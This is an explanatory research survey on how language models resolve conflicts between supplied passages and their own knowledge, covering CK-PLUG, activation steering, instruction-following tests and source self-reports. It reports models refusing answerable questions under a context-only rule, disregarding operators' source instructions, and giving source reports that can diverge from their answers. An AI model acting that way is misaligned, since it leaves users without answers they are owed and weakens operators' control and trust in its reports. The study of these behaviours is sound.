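### CK-PLUG: mixing two predictions

CK-PLUG, the method in *Parameters vs. Context*, adjusts the model's output probabilities rather than its activations. Bi, Liu and colleagues released it in 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. For each token of the answer, the model makes one prediction with the supplied passage and one without it. CK-PLUG mixes the two predictions only if the passage has made the model less certain.

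The check uses entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

Here *p* is the probability of each possible next token, and the sum runs over all of them. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads out. The method treats a token as a possible conflict if entropy is higher with the passage than without it. The researchers reason that a passage makes the model more confident if it agrees with the model's own knowledge and less confident if it contradicts it.

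Let *p*₀(*x*) be the probability of token *x* without the passage and *p*₁(*x*) its probability with the passage. When the test finds a conflict, each candidate token gets the score

*s*(*x*) = α log *p*₀(*x*) + (1 − α) log [*p*₁(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*)],

and the method converts the scores back into probabilities. The first term favours tokens that the model would predict from its own knowledge. The second favours tokens that the passage made more probable. The number α (alpha) runs from 0, which gives all the weight to the passage's effect, to 1, which gives all the weight to the model's own knowledge. Only tokens that rank near the top on one of these two measures remain as candidates.

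### A worked example with Paris and London

Suppose the passage says that the capital of France is London, and each possible answer is one token. Without the passage, the model gives Paris a probability of 0.90, London 0.05 and everything else 0.05. With the passage, Paris falls to 0.40, London rises to 0.55 and everything else stays at 0.05, so London is the unmodified model's most likely answer.

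Entropy is 0.57 without the passage and 1.22 with it. It has gone up, so the test finds a conflict.

With α at 0, the result depends only on the ratios *p*₁/*p*₀, which are 0.55/0.05 = 11 for London, 0.40/0.90 = 0.44 for Paris and 1 for everything else. London's probability is therefore 11/12.44, or about 88%. With α at 1, the passage has no effect and Paris returns to 90%. The table shows these and two other settings.

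| Answer | No passage | With passage, unmodified | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | Automatic α (0.68) | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 90% | 40% | 3.6% | 39.6% | 63.8% | 90% |
| London | 5% | 55% | 88.4% | 46.4% | 24.7% | 5% |
| Other | 5% | 5% | 8.0% | 14.0% | 11.5% | 5% |

At α = 0.5, the two *p*₀ terms cancel and the score is half of log *p*₁(*x*). This flattens the original probabilities but keeps them in the same order, so London still comes first. A setting of 0.5 therefore keeps whatever preference the model already had between the two sources, rather than making them equal.

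The automatic mode removes the need to choose α. It compares the two entropies:

α = *H*₁ / (*H*₀ + *H*₁),

where *H*₀ is the entropy without the passage and *H*₁ the entropy with it. In the example this is 1.22/1.79, or about 0.68, and Paris becomes the most probable answer.

This rule can push the answer towards the model's own knowledge but never towards the passage. The test finds a conflict only when *H*₁ is larger than *H*₀, so the automatic α is always above 0.5 when it has any effect. This helps in the France example. But suppose a model trained before the 2026 World Cup final reads a correct report that Spain won, and the probabilities for Argentina and Spain are those given above for Paris and London. The automatic mode would then favour Argentina.

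The entropy test can also miss a conflict. If a more persuasive passage raised the probability of London to 0.96 and left Paris at 0.02, entropy would fall to 0.28. The test would miss the conflict, and the model would almost certainly answer London whatever the value of α. This is a serious weakness because fluent false passages are the ones models accept most readily.

### How far CK-PLUG moves real models

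The table gives Bi, Liu and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions passages in which false answers replace the correct ones. The last column is the memorization ratio, the share of answers that came from memory among those that matched either the passage or the model's memory.

| Setting | Answer matched the passage | Answer matched memory | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
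| Unmodified | 43.9% | 34.1% | 43.5% |
| α = 0 | 63.5% | 7.3% | 9.9% |
| α = 0.5 | 44.7% | 32.5% | 42.1% |
| α = 1 | 22.5% | 57.6% | 71.9% |

The ratio ranged from 9.9% to 71.9% and changed fairly smoothly in between. The paper's abstract gives 42.1% as the figure for the unmodified model, but its table lists that figure under α = 0.5. The unmodified model and α = 0.5 differ only slightly, as we would expect from the cancellation in the formula.

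Even with α at 1, more than a fifth of the answers still matched the false passage, probably because the method leaves a token alone when the passage makes the model more certain. Removing this certainty test isn't a good solution, because mixing the predictions for every token reduced the share of Llama-3-8B's outputs that contained either source's answer from 83.7% to 53.8% at α = 0 and to 73.2% at α = 1. With the test in place, the share stayed between 82.4% and 86.7%. Many tokens in an answer are ordinary words such as "the" and "of", and changing their probabilities can spoil the sentence.

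In an appendix, the researchers give a stricter version of the test, which they used in their experiments with a threshold that varied between models. As printed, this version could never detect a conflict, because it would require a negative entropy. The formula presumably contains an error, so anyone who wants to reproduce the results would need to check the code.

With ordinary retrieved passages, the automatic mode beat standard retrieval in 20 of 24 comparisons across four models and six tasks, including trivia, fact-checking and conversation. Most gains were under 2 points. The largest was on fact-checking with Llama-2-7B, where accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.6%.

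### Steering with a difference between averages

In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (October 2026), Lou, Hu and colleagues found a direction without fine-tuning a model or writing instructions about sources. They gave the model each question twice, once alone and once after a false passage. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly without the passage, in the original wording and four others, but incorrectly with it.

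The next step was to choose a layer. At each layer they averaged the activations at the final token, once over the prompts with only a question and once over those with a passage. They compared the two averages by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between them, and chose the layer where the angle was widest, leaving out the final layer. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 10. The steering direction *v* is the average without the passage minus the average with it. While the model reads a new prompt, the method adds a multiple of this direction:

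*h′* = *h* + α*v*.

A positive α pushes the model towards its own knowledge, and a negative α pushes it towards the context. This α has a different scale from the one in CK-PLUG. Minder and colleagues' control sets the value along a direction to a fixed number, while this control shifts the existing value.

Lou and colleagues compared nine methods on four models. The table shows results for six of them on NQ-Swap, a set of questions whose passages have a false answer swapped in. "Memory" is the share of outputs that contained only the remembered answer when the researchers steered towards memory, and "context" is the share that contained only the passage's answer when they steered towards the context. ContextFocus is another activation steering method, and CSKS uses separate proxy models to make the main model more or less sensitive to the context. SpARE splits activations into many features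 and adjusts those linked to each source.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, memory | Llama-3.1-8B, context | Gemma-2-9B, memory | Gemma-2-9B, context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 33.7% | 49.4% | 32.8% | 52.6% |
| ContextFocus | 44.6% | 56.8% | 45.2% | 58.1% |
| Minder and colleagues | 53.5% | 52.3% | 58.6% | 60.7% |
| CSKS | 52.4% | 57.2% | 66.3% | 62.9% |
| CK-PLUG | 54.5% | 53.4% | 74.7% | 64.3% |
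| SpARE | 58.7% | 52.7% | 77.3% | 68.3% |
| Lou and colleagues | 56.8% | 55.5% | 80.9% | 65.4% |

With the new direction, Llama's answers from memory rose from 33.7% to 56.8%, and its answers from the context rose from 49.4% to 55.5%. The method was the best for both kinds of answer on Qwen and Mistral, but for neither on Llama. It is also simpler than most of the methods it was compared with. The other three methods change attention components or individual neurons.

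These figures are much lower than the 73% and 83% that Minder and colleagues reported. In Lou and colleagues' test, Minder and colleagues' control reached only 52.3% towards the context on Llama, so its pair accuracy there could be no higher than that. The tests differ in many ways. Minder and colleagues asked for one-word answers about passages written to support a false fact, while Lou and colleagues searched the first 256 tokens of a free answer and counted a mention of both sources as a failure. Operators will probably get results closer to the lower figures, since most products don't limit answers to one word.

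### What the direction represents

Lou and colleagues interpret their direction as a preference between competing sources, but it could more simply mark whether the prompt contains a passage. To test this, they built other directions by comparing questions alone with questions that had an agreeing or irrelevant passage, neither of which creates a conflict.

On the ParaConflict set of conflicts, the original direction raised answers from memory from 15.9% to 86.5%. The direction from agreeing passages raised them to 72.6%, and the one from irrelevant passages to 74.0%, so about four fifths of the effect appeared without any conflict in the prompts used to build the direction. On a set of familiar sayings with unusual endings, the same three directions raised answers from memory from 67.1% to 84.1%, 71.7% and 75.3%, respectively, so only about a quarter to a half of the effect appeared without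 conflict. Conflict in the prompts seems to add something, but much of this control may consist of making the model act as if the passage were missing.

How often steering works can depend heavily on which activations are used to build the direction. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports this effect in three models when only those activations changed and the steering method stayed fixed. The best activations came from points where the model was about to produce the desired behaviour, and text that merely contained the behaviour was a less reliable source. This fits with the use of the prompt's last tokens in the methods above, though the best position varies between models. When Lou and colleagues steered at a later token than usual, Llama's answers from memory rose from 56.8% to 65.6%, but Qwen's fell from 54.6% to 47.1%.

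A direction can also work well on one set of questions and hardly at all on another. With the direction and strengths chosen on NQ-Swap, the share of answers Llama gave from memory rose from 15.8% to 83.9% on ParaConflict but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on CounterFact, another set of altered facts. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) describes a smaller test of steering in retrieval systems, with 40 conflicts and 40 cases where the model should decline to answer. Steering gave partial control, and the gains varied between models.

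Lou and colleagues also report gains on more realistic tasks. Llama's largest gain was from 62% to 82% on RGB, a test with retrieved passages. But RGB supplies deliberately false passages, and models score higher by repeating them. One answer counted as an improvement because the model changed the winner of the 2018 World Cup from France to Germany. That change would help an editor who wants the document's answer but harm a reader who wants the truth. On CRAG, which has more ordinary search results, Llama's score rose only from 23.7% to 25.8%.

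### The cost when there is no conflict

An operator who sets a number for a whole product applies it to every question, including those where the sources don't disagree. Lou and colleagues measured the resulting loss of accuracy by steering Llama on questions it had answered correctly, with no conflicting passage in the prompt. Its accuracy without steering was therefore 100%.

| Question set | Steered towards memory | Steered towards context |
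|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 98.0% | 85.5% |
| MacNoise | 80.8% | 86.7% |
| MemoTrap | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| CounterFact | 88.8% | 91.7% |

Steering towards memory made the model fail on up to a fifth of the questions it could otherwise answer from memory. Adding the same direction to the activations on every prompt can push them into a range they rarely reach in normal use. The researchers describe accuracy as largely preserved, but the loss on ordinary questions was 2 to 19 points, which could easily outweigh the gain on conflicts in a product where conflicts are rare.

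A system could avoid much of this by steering only when it detects a conflict, as CK-PLUG does with its entropy test, but it would then fail to steer when its detector misses a conflict.

### Why copying is easier to induce than recall

Steering a model toward supplied text and steering it toward its own knowledge may not be equally easy. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, January 2026) compared the two in three small models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Its steering direction, built from 7,642 items, was the average activation for irrelevant passages minus the average for relevant ones. In one item, the question was which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on, and the right answer was Antarctica. The relevant passage falsely placed the ridge in the Americas, while the irrelevant one mentioned the Americas as a source of seeds for gardeners.

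To induce copying, the researchers gave the model a vague sentence that mentioned the false answer, which it would normally disregard. They then subtracted 3 times the direction. This worked whether they applied it to the subject of the question, the false answer in the passage or the last token of the prompt. The text stayed fluent.

To induce recall, they started from a passage that stated the false answer with authority. They had to add 30 times the direction, ten times as large a push. This worked only on the tokens of the false answer, and it sharply raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. At 100 times the direction, the output became incoherent.

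Farahani and colleagues explain this by the models' attention. Once a relevant passage has drawn the model's attention to the false answer, steering toward recall has to break that link. Steering at the false answer reduced attention to it in later layers and increased attention to the subject of the question, and the remembered answer then became more probable. They argue that steering at the last token comes too late because the model is already relying on the passage. Copying only requires a stronger signal from a word that is already in the prompt.

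"Easier" here means that copying took a smaller push and the push did less damage, not that copying succeeded more often. On one set of questions, Gemma-2-2B's best result was 66% for recall and 34% for copying. The two tests are hard to compare, because in the copying test the model had to take its answer from a sentence that didn't address the question.

The prompt may also have contributed to the asymmetry. Its instruction was to copy a short answer from the context if one was present and otherwise to use the model's own knowledge. Steering towards recall worked against this instruction, while steering towards copying agreed with it. The researchers acknowledge that the prompt may have affected their results.

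Results from larger models don't show a consistent asymmetry. In Lou and colleagues' tests, steering at the end of the question moved Llama 23 points towards memory and 6 towards the context, while it moved Qwen 8 points towards memory and 19 towards the context. Some of this difference depends on where each model started, since a model that already follows the passage half the time has less room to move in that direction. The claim that copying is easier therefore has good support for small models instructed to copy, but much less in other cases.

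The finding about position would still matter to anyone building a "use your own knowledge" setting this way. If the control has to act on the false answer's tokens, the software must first locate them in the passage. Researchers know where the false answer is in an experiment because they put it there, but finding it in a retrieved web page would be the hardest part of building the setting.

### Access to the model, and answers that don't follow the setting

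Activation controls need access to the model's internal values. Operators who run an open-weight model on their own computers have this access. Those who use a closed model through an online service usually don't, and could use an activation control only if the developer built it into the service. CK-PLUG needs less access because it works with next-token probabilities, but a service that returns only finished text doesn't provide those either. CK-PLUG also requires two predictions for every token, one with the passage and one without.

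Both kinds of control change how often a model uses a source over many questions, but neither guarantees which source it will use for any one answer. Lou and colleagues' comparison included only questions that the model could answer correctly without the passage. Even when steered towards memory, Llama did not give only that answer on 43% of them.

Some answers don't change at all. In one of Lou and colleagues' examples, the model answered Antarctica when asked about George V Coast without a passage. Given a passage that places the coast in Africa, it answered Africa, even at the strongest setting they show. Other answers change only partly. A false passage about the *Titanic* led a model to write that the ship sank "in the Saint Petersburg in the North Atlantic Ocean", and steering towards the passage never removed the real location.

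Middle settings produce a similar mixture. When asked about the citizenship of Manolache Costache Epureanu, a nineteenth-century Romanian politician, Mistral changed its answer from "Cambodia" (the passage's answer) to "Romania and Cambodia" and then to "Romania" as the researchers raised α. Unlike the output of a system trained to report both sources, the middle answer doesn't show which source each country came from, so a reader would probably conclude that the man held two citizenships.

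Increasing the steering strength, α, further can reduce the number of valid outputs. On MacNoise, Llama produced 1,047 valid outputs without steering, 749 at α = 1.6, the strength Lou and colleagues had selected for steering towards memory, and only 159 at α = 2.0.

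## How reliably models obey an instruction about sources

Most operators and nearly all users lack the access that numerical controls require, but they can write an instruction such as "Answer only from the attached policy". Minder and colleagues showed that small models can learn to obey such instructions from 2,048 training examples. But most products run on general-purpose models without that training, so the case for a source setting depends on whether ordinary models follow such instructions.

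### Three instructions and three kinds of passage

Wu and colleagues wrote the context-only, context-first and memory-first rules as instructions in the system prompt, the part of the input where an operator sets rules for a product. They worded the instructions bluntly. In the context-only instruction, for example, they told the model to use relevant information "even if the knowledge is INCORRECT".

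The experiments combined each of three instructions with passages that matched the model's knowledge, contradicted it or had nothing to do with the question, for nine combinations in total. In the matching and conflicting cases, exactly one passage was relevant, and it was placed at a random position among unrelated ones. One dataset had tests with up to 1,000 passages in total. The models were the instruct versions of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

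Two of the three datasets consist of existing questions, 1,274 from HotpotQA and 1,415 from DisentQA. The researchers built the third, URAQ, which has 231 questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote simple facts, such as "a hummingbird can hover", and a false version of each. It then wrote a question that takes four steps of reasoning and has a different answer under each version. The researchers kept a question only if all the models correctly answered a simpler question about the underlying fact.

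No model got all nine combinations right on more than half the questions in any dataset. Qwen2.5-72B did best, and Llama-3.1-8B sometimes scored close to zero. The larger model in each family did much better than the smaller one, scoring up to 36 to 38 points higher on DisentQA.

### What a score below 50% means

This measure is much stricter than ordinary accuracy, because one mistake in nine fails the whole question. If a model were right 90% of the time in each combination and its mistakes were independent, it would pass 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of the questions. It would need to be right about 92.6% of the time in each combination to pass half. If its mistakes all fell on the same questions, it would need to be right only 50% of the time in each combination to pass half. A low score therefore doesn't show how often a model disobeys.

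Like pair accuracy, the measure is good at detecting a model that ignores its instructions. For the France question, the right answer is Paris in six of the nine combinations, London in two and "I don't know" in one. A model that always answered Paris would be right two thirds of the time but would score zero on the full set.

Some failures have little to do with obedience, though. URAQ questions take four steps, and the models were told to give the final answer directly, so a model could choose the right source and still reason badly. When asked whether plants make their food by photosynthesis or "moonthesis", one model answered "No" after seeing a single irrelevant passage, but explained that the right word was photosynthesis after seeing 1,000 passages. Models often answered "no", "none" or "0" when the passages were irrelevant, and they improved with more passages partly because they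 started to write out their reasoning.

Under the memory-first instruction, a model that answers London may have disobeyed, or it may have been unsure about France and used the passage as instructed. Screening the facts makes the second explanation less likely on URAQ, but Wu and colleagues say that the two older datasets do not control for what a model knows.

### Results by instruction and by model family

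Wu and colleagues also scored each instruction separately, counting a question as correct if the model handled all three kinds of passage under that instruction. The context-only instruction generally scored highest. On HotpotQA, the Qwen models scored at least 7.7 points higher with it than with the other two instructions, though the gap shrank as the number of passages grew. For Llama, the gap could reverse, with the context-only score as much as 12.5 points lower at 32 passages.

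The context-only instruction lowered scores when the passage was right. On matching passages, Qwen2.5-7B scored up to 12.1 points lower than with the other instructions, and Llama-3.1-8B scored up to 4.1 points lower. To help explain the drop, the table shows how many errors were "I don't know" in a sample of 100 for each model and dataset. The model made these errors only under the context-only instruction, even though the passage contained the answer.

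| Model | URAQ | DisentQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 70% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74% | 84% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% | 92% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97% | 98% | 95% |

Most of these errors were refusals, and the larger model in each family refused more often than the smaller one. If an operator adds the instruction "use only the documents" to a product, some users will therefore probably be told that the documents don't contain an answer when they do.

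With conflicting passages, moving from the other instructions to context-only raised Qwen's accuracy by nearly 20 points but lowered Llama's by up to 10.2. With irrelevant passages, where the right response to the context-only instruction is "I don't know", Qwen's accuracy barely changed as the researchers added more passages, but Llama's fell by up to 60.1%. To count as correct here, a model also had to answer the same question correctly from a matching passage, so some of Llama's fall may come from failing to find the relevant passage in a long input. The same instruction in a system prompt can therefore have quite different effects after an operator switches models.

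Wu and colleagues unfortunately discuss the context-first and memory-first results mostly together. Comparing them directly on conflicting passages would be the clearest test of whether a model can switch which source it prefers when asked.

### "Completely ignore any statements from users or documents"

In their main experiments, Li, Chu and colleagues placed short claims from a user or a document before multiple-choice questions. They also tried adding an instruction about sources to the system prompt. The figures they discuss are for Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

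| Instruction | Reliance on own knowledge | Resistance to wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 0.453 |
| Only your own knowledge | 60.0% | 0.565 |
| Only the user's statement | – | 0.332 |

The researchers estimated how much the odds of a correct answer rose when the model's own answer was right, when the user made a correct claim, and when a document made one. Reliance on own knowledge is the first estimate divided by the sum of all three, so it isn't the share of answers that came from memory. On common-sense questions with no instruction, the estimates were 17.44, 11.37 and 22.46, so reliance was 17.44/51.27, or 34.0%. On mathematics it was 57.2%, and the average of the two is the 45.6% in the table.

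Resistance, the share of correct answers the model keeps when given wrong claims, is simpler to interpret. A model that followed the instruction and completely ignored outside statements would keep nearly all its correct answers, but this one lost 43.5% of them.

The researchers also found that the own-knowledge instruction did not make the model less likely to accept correct claims. They count this in the instruction's favour, and it is good for users who want more right answers. But a model using only its own knowledge would have repeated its mistakes instead of accepting corrections, so this result is further evidence that the instruction only partly controlled which source the model used.

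The fall in resistance under the user-only instruction should be interpreted the opposite way. If the user is wrong and the model is told to rely only on the user, an obedient model should give the wrong answer. Lower resistance is then a sign of obedience, but it also means more wrong answers.

The test procedure probably made the instruction look weaker than it is. According to the paper's appendix, the model wrote its reasoning without seeing the source instruction. The researchers then added the instruction to the system prompt and asked for a final answer, with the finished reasoning still in place. If the model had already accepted a wrong claim in its reasoning, the instruction came too late to change that reasoning. But the researchers saw the same general pattern with thinking switched off, so the procedure can't be the whole explanation.

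### Tests on larger commercial models

These experiments used open models, most of them small and all now well behind the best available. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested three closed models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and two large open ones (DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick). Each model received a question, such as who directed a certain film, and a sentence with a false answer. The prompt began with either "Based ONLY on document" or "Use your own knowledge". The study made 1,000 calls, about 100 for each combination of model and instruction.

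All five models gave the document's answer nearly 100% of the time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, they still gave the document's answer between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. The instruction had a statistically significant effect on every model.

The near-perfect score for following the document under "Based ONLY on document" is weak evidence that these models obey the instruction, because they nearly always give the document's answer without it. In a larger experiment with the same kind of question and no instruction, Claude gave the document's answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 97.6%. Only the own-knowledge instruction required the models to change their behavior, and for at least one model it failed more often than it worked.

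Missing knowledge may explain part of that failure. The questions covered obscure subjects as well as famous ones, and a model that has never learned who directed a film has no answer of its own to replace the document's. The instruction "Use your own knowledge" also doesn't rule out using the document, so a model could reasonably use both. Stricter wording might have worked better.

The result agrees with Sun and colleagues' test of GPT-5.2. In both studies, a strong model had the most trouble ignoring supplied text.

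A model is slightly more likely to keep its own answer if it gives that answer before seeing the document. When Jeripity Venkata had models answer from memory and then showed them the conflicting sentence as a new source, Claude still adopted the document's answer 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Models kept their answers more often on well-known facts than on obscure ones. Llama 4 Maverick switched on 84.6% of the least popular subjects and 53.8% of the most popular.

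Recent models look more reliable in tests of other kinds of instruction. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) measures whether a model keeps to an operator's rule when a user asks it to break the rule. GPT-5.4 complied 98.4% of the time with a simply worded rule and 100% with a firmer one, while Qwen3-235B went from 33.1% to 70.6%. Firmer wording doesn't always help, and DeepSeek V3.1 dropped from 88.6% to 41.1% with the strictest wording. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) counted 660 instruction violations by GPT-5 and 1,121 by the older GPT-4o.

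This progress may not carry over to instructions about sources. Anyone can check whether a reply follows a rule such as "don't discuss prices", but "use only your own knowledge" restricts where the answer comes from, and the model has to follow it while the competing answer is still in its input. There seems to be no published test of source instructions on the models that have since replaced GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and little on commercial models given long documents or instructions that rank sources by preference. Nobody outside the companies can therefore say whether the failures Wu and colleagues found persist in the best current systems.

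### When a change of format looks like a change of source

Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tested six commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 125 questions. The context was a list of short database facts, for example that Sungkyunkwan University is in South Korea. A "strict" prompt told the model to answer "using only the provided facts". The score was F1, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how closely the words of an answer match the correct one.

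With no facts supplied, the models scored 0.035 under the strict prompt and 0.299 on the same questions when simply asked to answer to the best of their knowledge. Under the strict prompt, they evidently withheld many answers they could have given, as instructed. Likewise, when the supplied facts belonged to a different question, they scored 0.005 under the strict prompt and 0.231 under a "permissive" prompt that also allowed the model's own knowledge. These models seem to follow an "only the text" instruction well even when the text is useless, unlike Llama 3.1 in Wu and colleagues' test.

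Canedo then tried to measure whether the strict instruction reduces accuracy when the supplied facts are correct, but the scoring made the comparison fail. The strict prompt required a line beginning "Answer:", followed by the evidence. The permissive prompt set no format, so models usually replied in ordinary sentences. The scoring program looked for the "Answer:" line and, if there wasn't one, used a cruder method to find the answer in the text.

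Suppose a model answers Paris under both prompts, but writes "Answer: Paris" under the strict prompt and "France's capital city is Paris." under the permissive one. A scoring program that looks only for the "Answer:" line gives the second reply no credit. The researcher sees accuracy change with the instruction and may conclude that the model switched sources, even though its answer stayed the same.

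The backup method recovered 76 replies, all of them under the permissive prompt. The permissive prompt scored 0.045 higher than the strict one with the backup on, but 0.039 lower with it off. Both differences were statistically significant, and both came from the same set of replies. More data would not settle which prompt is better, because the error is in the scoring.

With the backup method on, the strict prompt barely lowered scores on questions the models couldn't answer unaided but lowered them by 0.127 on questions they knew well. This difference could plausibly be explained by the instruction keeping the models from using what they knew. With the backup method off, the drop on well-known questions was only 0.024, which was not statistically significant. Canedo reports that the comparison can't be measured with this setup.

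An earlier version of the study made another mistake by comparing models that had the facts and the strict prompt with models that had neither. The facts appeared to lower performance on the hardest questions by up to 0.338, but this harm disappeared when both groups had the strict prompt. The models without the facts had done better only because they were free to use what they knew, so Canedo retracted the finding.

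The format problem may affect other tests of source instructions to different degrees. Wu and colleagues asked for a short answer inside the same tag under every instruction, and Li, Chu and colleagues asked for a single letter, so format should have varied less. Jeripity Venkata asked for no particular format and scored replies by searching for matching text. A reply such as "The document says London, but the capital is Paris" contains both answers, and a model is more likely to write this kind of reply when told to use its own knowledge. Some of the 6% to 71% could be such replies.

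Canedo proposes requesting the same format under both instructions, checking the scorer by hand on both kinds of reply, and varying the format and the source restriction separately. An operator testing a source setting could take the first two precautions with little effort.

### Overriding an instruction that doesn't suit the task

A model may sometimes disobey an instruction because it does what it would normally do for that kind of question. In *Compliance versus Sensibility*, Tan, Valentino and colleagues (2026) studied this using instructions about how to reason rather than which source to use. Each problem called for deduction (applying a general rule), induction (inferring a rule from examples) or abduction (looking for the most likely explanation). The researchers told models which type of reasoning to use, often one that didn't suit the problem, such as deduction for a number sequence.

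Across all the tests, models ignored an unsuitable instruction and used the type that suited the task in 43.5% of cases. They followed an unsuitable instruction in 18.6%. In most of the remaining cases, the instruction was suitable and the model followed it. So when the instruction and the task conflicted and the model followed one or the other, it obeyed the instruction about 30% of the time.

The models apparently encoded the instruction. Tan and colleagues could tell from activations in the middle and later layers which type of reasoning the prompt had requested, and the models' confidence in their answers fell when that type didn't suit the problem. Activation steering increased compliance by up to 29%. Larger models generally used the type that suited the problem more often, with GPT-5.1 highest at 88.1%. If source instructions work the same way, more capable models won't necessarily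 follow them more reliably.

The comparison is limited because choosing a method of reasoning is different from choosing a source, and most people would be glad if a model ignored an instruction to solve a puzzle the wrong way. But an instruction about sources can also look like a mistake. The editor who wants the draft's answer is asking for the statement that London is the capital of France, and a model that favours the sensible reading of a task may correct her instead. Explaining why she wants the draft's answer might help, though this experiment didn't test that.

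Tan and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to classify the models' reasoning, and they warn that models sometimes copied phrases from the instruction, such as "logically certain", without reasoning in that way. A reply that opens with "According to the document" could similarly mislead a reader about where the answer came from.

### Asking the model which source it used

An instruction may not guarantee which source a model uses, so a user might ask the model afterwards where its answer came from. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) examines how models produce their reply to that question, using four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and 155 simple facts. In one example, the document says that the capital of France is Tokyo, and the model answers "Tokyo". The researchers then ask the model for the source of its answer, and it has to reply "context" or "knowledge".

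The model could reply by checking the document again for the answer. To test this, the researchers edited the model's cache, which stores the results of processing earlier text so that the model needn't process it again. After the model had answered, they removed the document from the cache or replaced it with an irrelevant one. No reply changed in any of the four models, although they could quote the new document when asked.

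Next they took two runs with the same question and answer, Paris, but different documents. In one run the document said that Paris is the capital, and the model reported "context". In the other the document was irrelevant, and the model reported "knowledge". When the researchers copied the cached question and answer from one run into the other, the report changed to match in 100% of cases, even though the text, including the document, stayed the same. The report therefore depends on something left over from answering, which is more encouraging than if the model were guessing afterwards.

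The 100% figure doesn't show that the reports are accurate, because it covers only runs in which both the answer and the report were what the researchers expected. They kept only those runs to see what an edit would change. In most conditions, 92% to 100% of runs passed this check, but the tasks were very easy, with one-sentence documents and well-known facts.

A side experiment gives better evidence of how the two smaller models responded when the instruction varied. Afendulev and colleagues used one prompt to tell the models to prefer a relevant document, and another to tell them that the document might be wrong and to favour memory. They counted the facts for which a model used the false document under the first prompt, used its memory under the second, used its memory under both when the document was irrelevant, and reported its source correctly every time. Qwen3-8B did so for 77.9% of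 the facts and OLMo-3-7B for 48.4%. Each model therefore followed both instructions on at least that share of the facts, so an untrained model can obey fairly often when the question is this simple.

A model's answer and its report can also disagree. Steering the cached values after the model had answered reversed nearly every report but left the answer unchanged. Steering in the same direction while the model was still answering moved 51% of Qwen's answers and 71% of OLMo's from the document to memory, although the prompt told both models to use the document.

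A model's report that it used "context" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the model took its answer from the document or only that a relevant document was available, and the experiments don't separate the two. This doesn't matter if the model answers Tokyo because the document does and its own memory has Paris, since the answer shows which source it used. But if the document and the model's memory both have Paris, the report is the user's only evidence of the source, and there is no known correct answer to check it against.

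## A setting compared with a single default

Models often, but not always, follow instructions about whether to rely on supplied text or their own knowledge, so a setting that controls this could produce more wrong answers than a fixed default. Whether it does depends on how much the model's uses differ and how often the model follows the chosen setting.

### What each design has in its favour

A fixed default is predictable, and nobody can set it wrongly. If a firm knows that its model always puts relevant text first, it can work out how the model will treat a new handbook without checking the settings. The developer can test the default with text that agrees with the model, text that contradicts it, irrelevant text and no text. Offering three rules instead of one raises the number of tests from four to twelve, and testing different wordings of the instruction adds more.

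Every product needs a default, because many people will ask a question without choosing a source. The choice is whether to add a setting that lets people override that default.

The argument for a setting is that different uses need different answers. When a text wrongly names London as the capital of France, an editor checking that text needs the answer London, but someone searching the web needs Paris. A single default will therefore be wrong for some uses, but this example doesn't show that such failures are common enough to justify a setting.

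### A worked comparison

An invented example shows how these factors interact. It covers only conflict questions on which exactly one source is right, meaning it gives the answer the person needs. Each deployment (a product in use) gets the same number of questions. The text is right on 90% of them in 70% of deployments, and on 20% of them in the other 30% of deployments.

- Context-first everywhere: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69
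- The right rule in each deployment: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87
- The wrong rule in each deployment: 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.13

A perfectly used setting therefore beats the default by 18 percentage points. Now let *r* be the probability that the right rule takes effect, the same in every deployment. The setting's score is

0.87*r* + 0.13(1 − *r*) = 0.13 + 0.74*r*,

which is higher than 0.69 only when *r* is above about 0.76. If the right rule takes effect three times in four, the setting does slightly worse than the default.

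*r* is lower when the operator sometimes chooses the wrong rule or the model sometimes fails to follow the chosen one. If the operator chooses correctly 85% of the time and the model independently follows the choice 85% of the time, *r* is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15, or 0.745, just below the break-even point. The second product covers wrong choices that the model doesn't follow. If both rates are 90%, *r* is 0.82 and the setting scores about 74%.

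This assumes that models disobey equally in both directions, but in Jeripity Venkata's tests most of the disobedience came when models were told to use their own knowledge. Suppose that every act of disobedience means following the text. Let *m* be how often the model obeys an instruction to use its own knowledge, and *e* how often operators choose the wrong rule. The score becomes

0.69 + *m*(0.18 − 0.74*e*).

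The setting now beats the default whenever operators choose wrongly less than about 24% of the time, however poorly the model follows it. Wrong choices can make the setting harmful, but failures to follow it only reduce its benefit, because the model then behaves as it would under the default.

The result also depends on how many deployments have unreliable text. The table keeps the other figures the same.

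| Deployments with unreliable text | Context-first everywhere | Right rule in each | *r* needed to beat the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 89% | 0.92 |
| 30% | 69% | 87% | 0.76 |
| 50% | 55% | 85% | 0.57 |

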